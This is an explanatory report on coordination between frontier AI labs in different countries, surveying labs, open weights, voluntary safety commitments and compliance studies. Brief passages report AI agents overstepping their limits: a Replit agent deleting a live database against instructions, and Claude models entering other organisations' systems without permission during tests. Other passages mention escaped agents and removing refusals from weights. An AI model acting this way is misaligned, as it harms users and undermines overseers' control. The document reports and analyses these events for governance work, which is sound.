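# Coordination between frontier AI labs in different countries

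## What would coordination between AI labs in different countries involve?

Coordination between AI labs means that companies competing to build the most capable AI systems agree to handle some of the dangers together. They might share what they learn about unsafe behaviour, test their models in the same way, warn each other after an accident, or hold back from building something. Most of these companies are American or Chinese, and their governments treat AI as a source of economic and military strength, which makes even modest arrangements awkward. Unlike airlines from rival countries, AI labs do not routinely pool accident data.

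### The labs

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. That level rises as new models improve, so a lab can drop off the frontier without its models getting any worse. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, defines frontier AI by what the systems can do and sets no fixed threshold for size or computing power.

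In late 2026 the leading AI labs are all American. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one Intelligence Index. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November to top the index with a score of 65. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked third with 61, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. OpenAI (the GPT models), Meta (Muse), xAI (Grok), Amazon, Nvidia and the startup Thinking Machines Lab also build large models in the United States.

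China is the only other country with many competing developers. The main ones are Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), the phone maker Xiaomi (MiMo), MiniMax and Baidu. In October, models from Xiaomi, Z.ai and Moonshot scored 46, 45 and 44 on the index. Large 4, from France's Mistral, scored 38 that month, the best result from outside the two leading countries. The Tom's Hardware article *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists at least five Chinese models above it.

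South Korea is the clearest case of a country trying to catch up with leading models that keep improving. Its government launched a competition in 2025 to produce a national model, and three teams remain, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reported that the ministry had dropped a fourth team, Motif Technologies, even though Motif's model then ranked tenth in the world. The project first aimed for about 95 percent of the performance of the leading global models. Officials have since conceded that the field has changed too much for that target, and they plan a separate frontier programme worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) from March 2027, as Lee (2026) described in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*.

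The Gulf's developers are public institutions in Abu Dhabi. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released six K2 Horizon models in September, the largest with 375 billion parameters, according to the state news agency WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026). The Technology Innovation Institute makes the smaller Falcon models, some of which specialise in Arabic. Russia's best-known developers are Sber, a state-controlled bank, and the internet company Yandex. No Russian model on the index scored higher than Mistral's 38, the highest score from outside the United States and China.

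Countries differ also in what their labs give away. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and an open-weight model is one whose developer publishes them, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and change it. A closed model stays on servers that the lab controls, and customers reach it over the internet. The strongest American models are closed, while most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Open weights are less than open source in the usual sense: Mozilla (2026), in *The State of Open Source AI*, examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the full recipe for the training data. (The K2 Horizon release, which came later, does include data and code.)

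*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index built for comparisons over time. On December 3, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

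These figures probably understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Raschka points out that labs may also have reached a given score earlier with models they had not released.

### Why the risks cross borders

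Leaving each government to oversee only the labs on its own soil works badly for AI, because a model is a file that can be copied across borders and its effects travel over networks. This approach works better for factories, since a government can inspect its own and mostly leave foreign ones to foreign governments.

Once a lab publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has one can train away the refusals the lab built in. The consequences can reach other countries. For example, Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and in the meantime people can find the flaw by reading the fix. In an October 2026 study listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM 5.3, whose weights the Chinese lab Z.ai had published, turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases. This put Firefox users at risk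 whatever country they were in.

Publishing model weights also helps defenders. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, came under cyberattack, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then used the open-weight model GLM for its defence, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Proposals for a joint rule against publishing weights need to account for cases like this.

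Stealing a model has much the same result as publishing it, except that the lab doesn't choose it and only the thief gets the model. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on an ordinary external drive. Mozilla's recommended set-up for running them, however, requires 64 or more AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The main concern is therefore theft by a state or a well-funded company rather than a lone hacker. The same hardware requirement limits who can make full use of the largest published models.

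AI agents are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention. An agent can damage anything its permissions and connections let it reach, in any country. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a company's live business database even though the user had asked it to pause code changes. The World Internet Conference writing group uses the case to show how risk has moved from what a model writes to what it does.

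People abroad can misuse a model that never leaves its lab's servers. Grey-market resellers in China sell access to Anthropic's Claude through proxies in other countries, according to an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. Some also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data, which other developers can use for distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). A lab that sees only the reseller's account is unlikely to know who is using the model or why.

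### Four kinds of coordination

Labs could respond to these risks jointly in several ways, which differ mainly in what they cost the lab that takes part.

The easiest form of coordination is sharing safety findings, such as which tricks get past a model's safeguards, which training methods produce deception, and which protections held up. The World Internet Conference report is a modest example. Zeng Yi, a Chinese researcher, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, led the programme behind it, and its list of members, experts and contributors includes people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax and Tencent alongside European safety groups. The assessments draw on public information, so taking part exposed no lab's secrets. Sharing gets riskier as the findings get more useful, because people can use a precise account of how a safeguard fails to defeat it.

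Common testing standards are harder for labs to accept, because a lab that accepts them can no longer choose the tests that suit it. Several frontier labs have a frontier safety policy, which is a set of published rules on which dangers the lab tests for and what it will do if a model shows them. Each lab writes its own policy, so two labs can both report that their models passed cyberattack tests and mean quite different things.

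Results from the same test can mislead if nobody has settled the testing conditions. On one of Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity tests, whose results Tom's Hardware reproduced, Mistral Large 4 scored 82 percent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra zero and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 one percent. The two American models' scores almost certainly reflect refusals rather than a lack of hacking ability, since both declined some of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra scored 37 percent to Mistral's 16 on another test in the same set. Ability would matter to someone who stole the weights and trained away the refusals. A shared standard would have to specify whether testers are measuring ability or how often a model refuses, and whether labs must hand over a version that doesn't refuse.

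A third kind of coordination is warning each other of incidents. Replit responded to the deleted database by adding safeguards, such as separating development databases from live ones. Under an incident-sharing arrangement, it would also have promptly told every other company whose agents can access customers' data how the failure happened, including companies in China, and they could have checked their own products that week.

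A lab that reports an accident gives competitors, regulators and people who may sue it information they can use against it. If the accident involved an unreleased model, the report also reveals something about what that model can do. Few governments have set up systems for this kind of reporting. The World Internet Conference writing group assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

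Joint limits on capability or pace require the most from labs. Suppose a lab in California and a lab in Beijing each promised to use no more than a set amount of computing power for training over the next year. Both would give up capabilities they could have sold. If one cheated, the other would also fall behind it, so neither has much reason to sign without a way to check. Sharing incident reports is less risky because a lab whose rival stays silent misses a warning but doesn't fall behind.

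A limit of this sort is a form of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. The ChinaTalk analysis counts restrictions on computing power, or on the use of AI to automate AI research, as pacing, but not a rule that makes labs hold finished models back for longer testing. If a lab finishes a model in March but doesn't sell it until September, its own researchers can still use it during those six months.

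That distinction matters because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. AI research is mostly software work, so a model that can program on its own can do part of the work of designing the next one, which may then do a larger part. If this loop speeds up progress much, the stage that most needs slowing happens inside the lab before any release, so a rule about release dates would not slow it. Outsiders also find this stage the hardest to observe.

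Some supporters of coordination want less than this. The World Internet Conference group's summary calls for joint work on evaluation, verification (checking that others keep their promises), incident response, the governance of agents and open models, and help for countries with less capacity, but not for a common limit on how fast labs may advance.

### Agreements between labs and agreements between states

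Agreements between labs are usually voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no dedicated law requires a company to make or keep. Labs can make them quickly, and the people making them know the technology, but they don't bind labs that stay out. That is tolerable for sharing findings, since two participants can benefit even if a third ignores them, but it makes limits on pace almost unworkable. Four Chinese labs had models scoring between 39 and 46 on the October index, so if one had promised to limit its pace, three others of similar strength would have been free to carry on.

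An agreement between states binds governments, and it applies to a lab only when that lab's government turns it into a law, a licence condition or an order. This is slow, but it can cover every developer in a country, including those that would never have signed an agreement themselves.

In practice the two are hard to separate, because many labs can't commit to much without their governments. Some labs are more or less owned by the state. The Technology Innovation Institute, for instance, is the research arm of an Abu Dhabi government council, according to WAM's *UAE research innovations strengthen national AI capabilities* (2026). Other labs receive state support. The South Korean ministry picks the teams in its competition and planned to supply the three remaining teams with about 1,000 Nvidia chips in the second half of 2026, according to Lee. China supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot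 and Z.ai, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion, according to RedMonk in @IT. A lab with this kind of backing could hardly promise a foreign competitor that it would slow down without first asking its government.

American labs are private, but they also face legal limits. Export controls, which restrict the sale or transfer of chips, equipment and know-how abroad, may cover some of the technical detail that a useful safety exchange needs. Agreements between rivals to hold back their products can raise problems under competition law. The political climate can also change within days. @IT reported that less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the White House accused Chinese companies of illicit distillation and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models. A lab planning a joint project with Moonshot that month would have needed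 to know its government's position.

The American government can also affect how fast foreign labs progress, whether or not they sign an agreement. Mistral trained Large 4 on Nvidia chips, the Korean teams rely on them, and the United Arab Emirates is developing a vast data-centre campus jointly with the United States (The National, *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*, 2026). But Washington can't easily find out what an unreleased model can do unless the developer runs the tests and shares the results, so even a treaty between states would depend on the labs' cooperation.

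## What have labs in different countries agreed to so far?

AI companies have signed five main sets of safety promises since 2023: two at the White House, one at a summit in Seoul, one in China and one in Paris. All five are voluntary, and none sets a penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Only the Seoul commitments of May 2024 have both American and Chinese signatories.

### The first White House commitments

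On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced eight promises from seven American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, gives the full text. The companies said they would test the security of their systems before release, partly with independent experts, protect unreleased model weights from hackers and their own staff, and give outsiders a way to report flaws. They also promised to develop ways of telling users when content came from AI, publish what their systems could and couldn't do, study harms such as bias, and build AI for problems like cancer and climate change.

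The promise most relevant to coordination was to share information about managing risks with the rest of the industry, governments, civil society and academia. This included information about attempts to get around safeguards, which rivals could use immediately. The text didn't specify how or how quickly companies would share this information, or whether "the industry" included companies abroad.

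The companies agreed to start immediately, so the commitments had no deadlines. They also didn't specify any danger that would require a company to withhold a model. The only condition on releasing model weights was that companies do so intentionally and after considering the security risks. Meta, which was publishing its models' weights at the time, could therefore sign without changing that practice.

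The 20 other governments the administration said it had consulted included Japan, the United Kingdom, Kenya and Chile, but not China. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, including Canada's Cohere and Britain's Stability AI, and Apple followed in July 2024, but no Chinese company signed.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in the same month as the first White House commitments. It is an industry body for safety research and shared good practice. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, bringing it to six members, all American.

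The White House text had left information sharing vague, and the Forum gave its members a procedure for it. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse or tamper with models, and worrying new capabilities. If one member found a way to phrase requests that got past its model's safeguards, it would have an agreed way to warn the others. A Chinese lab whose model had the same weakness would not receive that warning through the Forum.

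### The Seoul commitments

Companies outside North America and Britain joined agreements through a series of international AI summits. At the first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, some developers agreed to give outside testers more access to models before release. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* puts the number of developers at eight, while Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* mentions four.

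The second summit produced a much fuller text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. On May 21, 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to them. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. South Korea had two signatories (Naver and Samsung Electronics), as did the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). Cohere signed from Canada, Mistral from France and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, from China.

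AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out what the labs promised. Much of it repeats the White House list, including outside testing, protection of weights and public reporting. The new part is a procedure for deciding when a model is too dangerous. Each lab must assess the risks of its models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how it chose them. It must also check how close its models are to those thresholds and say what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard can bring the risk back below the threshold, the lab promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

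Suppose a lab decides that a model able to guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen would be intolerable unless safeguards reliably blocked such requests. Under the Seoul text, the lab would have to say so in advance, rather than after paying to build such a model. It would also have to test its models for that ability and shelve any model that had it if the safeguards kept failing.

Each signatory also agreed to publish a safety framework covering severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. These frameworks are now usually called frontier safety policies. The Seoul text committed many labs to publishing a document that had previously been optional for them.

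However, the text leaves many decisions to each lab. It lists several things a threshold can be based on, including a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk or the safeguards in place, but it doesn't set any thresholds. A lab may also change its approach later, provided it announces the change and gives its reasons.

The rules on disclosure matter most for coordination between countries. A lab can keep details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. It should still share those details with "trusted actors", such as its home government, defined as the government of the country where it is headquartered. A Chinese lab and an American lab can thus each share sensitive test results with their own government without telling each other anything. The signatories agreed only "to work toward information sharing"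 between companies, which is weaker than the 2023 promise to share.

The text has no enforcement clause. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, the drafters approached several Chinese companies before the summit, and the low turnout among them did not necessarily mean a lack of interest. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined on February 7, 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic (MLex, 2025). That made 20 signatories, three of them Chinese. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists no later additions.

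Several of China's most important labs are missing from the list, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi. Of the three Chinese developers that scored highest on the October 2026 index, only Z.ai signed.

### China's own commitments

DeepSeek and Alibaba did sign China's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, announced in December 2024 under the country's AI Industry Alliance. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that 17 companies signed. They include Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, none of which is on the Seoul list.

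The Carnegie Endowment thought the Chinese commitments strongly resembled the international ones, despite their domestic branding. That is true of most of the six areas in the summary given by AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024):

- **Safety teams.** Chinese signatories set up teams to manage safety and risk. The Seoul text likewise asks labs to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources.
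- **Testing.** Both texts call for rigorous testing of models. Seoul's explicitly includes testing by outsiders.
- **Data protection.** This is a commitment in the Chinese text and has no counterpart in Seoul's.
- **Infrastructure security.** The Chinese text covers the security of infrastructure in general, whereas Seoul's concentrates on protecting unreleased weights and guarding against insiders.
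- **Transparency.** Both ask for more of it. Seoul's also says what a lab may keep private and who should see it instead.
- **Research.** Chinese signatories promise to support safety research. Seoul's signatories promise to keep improving their methods of assessing and reducing risk, and to study AI's effects on society.

The two texts are less alike on when to stop. AGORA's summary of the Chinese text mentions no thresholds, no promise to withhold a model that crosses one, and no date for publishing a safety framework. Going by that summary, DeepSeek could keep all its promises without saying what would make a model too dangerous to release. Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai can't do this without breaking the commitments they signed at Seoul.

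The Chinese commitments are still useful for coordination, because an American lab that wanted to discuss testing with Alibaba could start from something Alibaba has already accepted in public. But the two sets of companies made their commitments separately, and the Chinese text doesn't entitle a foreign lab to ask about Alibaba's test results.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Safety got less attention at the next summits. At New Delhi in February 2026, international labs and Indian developers such as Sarvam AI agreed to the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which don't deal with dangerous capabilities. The two commitments are to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI, as evidence for policy on jobs and skills, and to improve the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings.

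Safety returned to the agenda that autumn because of a series of accidents. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and OpenAI and Meta reported test incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On September 29, President Donald Trump and six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All six companies are American.

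The Accord's title misleads anyone who takes "super intelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", and the Accord applies to the frontier models that companies are training and selling now.

The Accord calls for "four layers of controls and audits". The first is a company's own controls, which monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both during training and after release. These controls must cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and must keep models from hacking into systems unintentionally. The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure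 the company fixes the problems. Banks manage risk in much the same way, so large companies should find the structure familiar.

The Accord is more precise than the earlier texts about who checks whom. It expects every company to have an outside assessor, whereas the Seoul commitments asked labs to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate".

The audit's weak point is that the company decides what its controls are meant to do. The auditor assesses whether they "are operating as intended", in the wording quoted by Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, so a lab with undemanding controls could pass as long as they worked as designed. The Accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so six auditors could apply six different standards. The companies did agree to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices,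 which might narrow the differences over time.

The Accord refers to fixing issues but, unlike the Seoul commitments, sets no thresholds and never requires a company to give up on a model. All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, though, so on paper the stricter promise still applies to them.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Its text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law, and that the companies will carry them out in any case. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that at the White House, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it or what it could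 do.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments and the Seoul text.

### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, on November 9, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held a meeting of about 50 participants, some by video, that ended in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, as did four civil society organisations and executives of ten companies. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), citing a Canadian government statement, lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral,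 OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also counts Japan among the endorsing governments, but the Canadian list does not include it.

Many of the ten are not frontier labs, including Hugging Face, the German image-generator company Black Forest Labs, and the British AI video company Synthesia. Only Anthropic and OpenAI, among the signatories, have models at the top of the field. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The American treasury secretary and the British prime minister took part in the meeting but did not sign for their countries.

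ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the commitments, drawing on a statement from the French presidency. Governments, developers and researchers promised to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with special attention to cyberattacks, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and to loss of human control. They also promised to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in one public repository.

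To make results comparable, a standard format would also have to record the conditions of each test and any refusals. Refusals probably explain why Mistral's model far outscored those of OpenAI and Anthropic on one cybersecurity test.

The signatories also agreed to strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control. They will study whether to create a dedicated international mechanism. For now, there is no agreed channel for OpenAI, for example, to warn Mistral about an escaped agent, and no deadline for doing so.

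Developers agreed to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate them, strengthen internal oversight, and set up ways to interrupt a system's operation. This last commitment means much less for open-weight models.

In the Paris Call, unlike the other texts, governments made commitments alongside companies. The governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. The Seoul text had gathered companies from six countries two years earlier, so the French presidency seems to overstate the Paris Call's novelty by presenting it as the first declaration to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response.

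The presidency's statement includes no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The declaration is open to new signatories, so a Chinese lab could still join.

### Who has signed what

The table shows the company signatories of the agreements that deal with dangerous capabilities, together with the members of the Frontier Model Forum.

| Agreement | United States | China | Other countries |
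|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023, with later additions | Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI | None | Cohere (Canada), Stability AI (United Kingdom) |
| Frontier Model Forum, members as of May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | None | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024, with additions of February 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 01.ai, MiniMax, Z.ai | Cohere (Canada), Mistral (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) |
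| China's AI Industry Alliance commitments, December 2024 | None | 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent | None |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | None | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, OpenAI | None | Black Forest Labs (Germany), Cohere (Canada), Domyn (Italy), Mistral (France), Sakana AI (Japan), Synthesia (United Kingdom) |

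Only Anthropic and OpenAI have joined everything open to American labs. Google and Meta signed the Accord but not the Paris Call, and Microsoft did the reverse. So the 2026 promises don't form a common set of rules, even among American labs.

The common ground between American and Chinese labs is limited to the Seoul text, which has 20 signatories. Google and Z.ai have both promised to set thresholds and to shelve a model they can't make safe. They made that promise to the public and, for the confidential details, to their own governments. Neither has to give the other a warning, a test result or an explanation. The two safety texts of 2026 have no Chinese signatories.

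Labs' promises have become more specific about procedure since 2023. Labs first promised that independent experts would do the testing "in part", and the Accord later gave outside testers a standing role and a board committee to report to. Labs also started with a general duty to describe a model's capabilities and limits, and the Paris signatories now want test results published in a shared format and a single repository.

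The newer texts are less specific about limits than the Seoul commitments. The Seoul signatories said they would abandon a model in the worst case. The Accord asks companies to fix problems, and the Paris Call asks them to be able to interrupt a system, without specifying when they should do so. None of the agreements caps the computing power a lab may use for training or restricts its use of AI to build the next model. The Seoul thresholds come closest to a joint limit on capability, but each lab sets its own and can change them later if it explains the change publicly.

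## What do such agreements achieve?

Voluntary AI commitments have got companies to publish more about safety. It's much less clear whether they have made models safer. Outsiders can't see most of the behaviour that the promises cover, and nobody knows what the companies would have done if they hadn't signed. Older agreements in chemicals, DNA synthesis and nuclear security have had decades to succeed or fail, so they give some idea of what makes signatories keep their promises.

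### Scores on the White House commitments

The most detailed study of compliance, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers the White House commitments of 2023. It splits the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it did what the question asked. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every question. They agreed on 76 percent of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

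The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple scored lowest with 13, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17 percent for this promise, and its results section gives 23 percent. The difference comes from Palantir, because its score is zero in the abstract's average but full marks in the results table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point. Their security may still have been good, since companies have good reasons not to describe how they guard their most valuable files. But at least one company satisfied each of the three questions, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

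The next-lowest score, 34 percent, was for encouraging outsiders to report flaws. Secrecy is a poor excuse for this score, because a company that pays people to find flaws has good reason to advertise that it does.

Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that generate either and mostly got the points automatically. All 16 reported what their models could do, which they would presumably have done anyway to sell those models.

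The results on information sharing are the most relevant to coordination. Every company belonged to an information-sharing forum, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only seven belonged to a forum that Wang and colleagues credited with passing on information about risks, in most cases the Frontier Model Forum. Nine companies got a point for sharing non-public information with other companies, and two, OpenAI and Anthropic, got one for sharing it with the government.

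There is still very little public information about what the Forum's members tell each other. In February 2026 the Forum announced that its members had "successfully shared" the kinds of information their agreement covers, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The Forum didn't specify which companies had shared information, what it was about, how often they shared it, or how detailed it was.

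Forum members averaged 74 percent in the White House study, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Membership may help, but it seems at least as likely that companies with large safety teams both join the Forum and write the sort of documents that earn points.

### Safety policies after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because signatories had to publish a frontier safety policy by the French summit of February 2025.

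METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of published policies called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An early edition names 11 of the 20 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose policy was a draft. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other seven had published nothing: 01.ai, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Z.ai.

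This edition still lists the trial version of OpenAI's policy, which OpenAI replaced in April 2025, so it dates from within about two months of the summit. It shows that roughly half the signatories kept a simple promise more or less on time, though it can't show whether any of them missed the deadline by a few days. MiniMax, 01.ai and Nvidia have a partial excuse because they signed only days before the summit.

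Nvidia published its policy later, which brought the total to 12. Nine of the 11 American signatories have a frontier safety policy, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a policy by November 2025. The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai and Mistral still had none in June 2026. They were then 16 months late but still counted as signatories.

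The timing of the policies is probably the best evidence that any of these agreements changed what companies did. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published their first policies in February 2025, around the time of the summit. Five companies in three countries are unlikely to have finished the same kind of document in the same month by chance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had policies when they signed, so this promise required nothing new of them.

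A company can easily publish a safety policy that is weak or vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. A more worrying finding was that the wording is often too vague for a reader to predict what a company will do, or to check afterwards whether it kept its word.

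A clear policy also needs someone to check that staff follow it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for outside reviews, which Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission. The six companies in the White House Accord have now gone a bit further. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls a month later. These promises are much easier to check than the Accord's original text, which had no dates, but the auditors still have no deadline for finishing.

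### How American and Chinese labs compare

The *AI Safety Index* is the main source that grades American and Chinese labs on the same scale. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities and whether it protects whistleblowers. Seven outside reviewers graded each company from public documents and a survey, using evidence up to June 3. The scores run from 0 to 4.3.

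| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety policy | Signed at Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
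| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | Yes |

Signing the Seoul commitments doesn't seem to predict much about a company's score. Z.ai, which signed, and Alibaba, which didn't, have practically identical scores. Mistral signed and scored lowest. The four highest-scoring companies all signed, but they are also large American labs with established safety teams. xAI is also American and signed, but it failed.

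The grades partly depend on how much each lab disclosed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer the survey, so the reviewers had less to give them credit for. The reviewers also thought the three Chinese labs' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the labs' own choices. If so, the gap between the Chinese labs and the American leaders would be even wider on voluntary measures alone.

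Four companies had slipped since the previous edition, in December 2025: OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek. Only Meta improved.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some policies let a lab lower its own safeguards when a competitor doesn't match them. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which introduced the policy's April 2025 version, says that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

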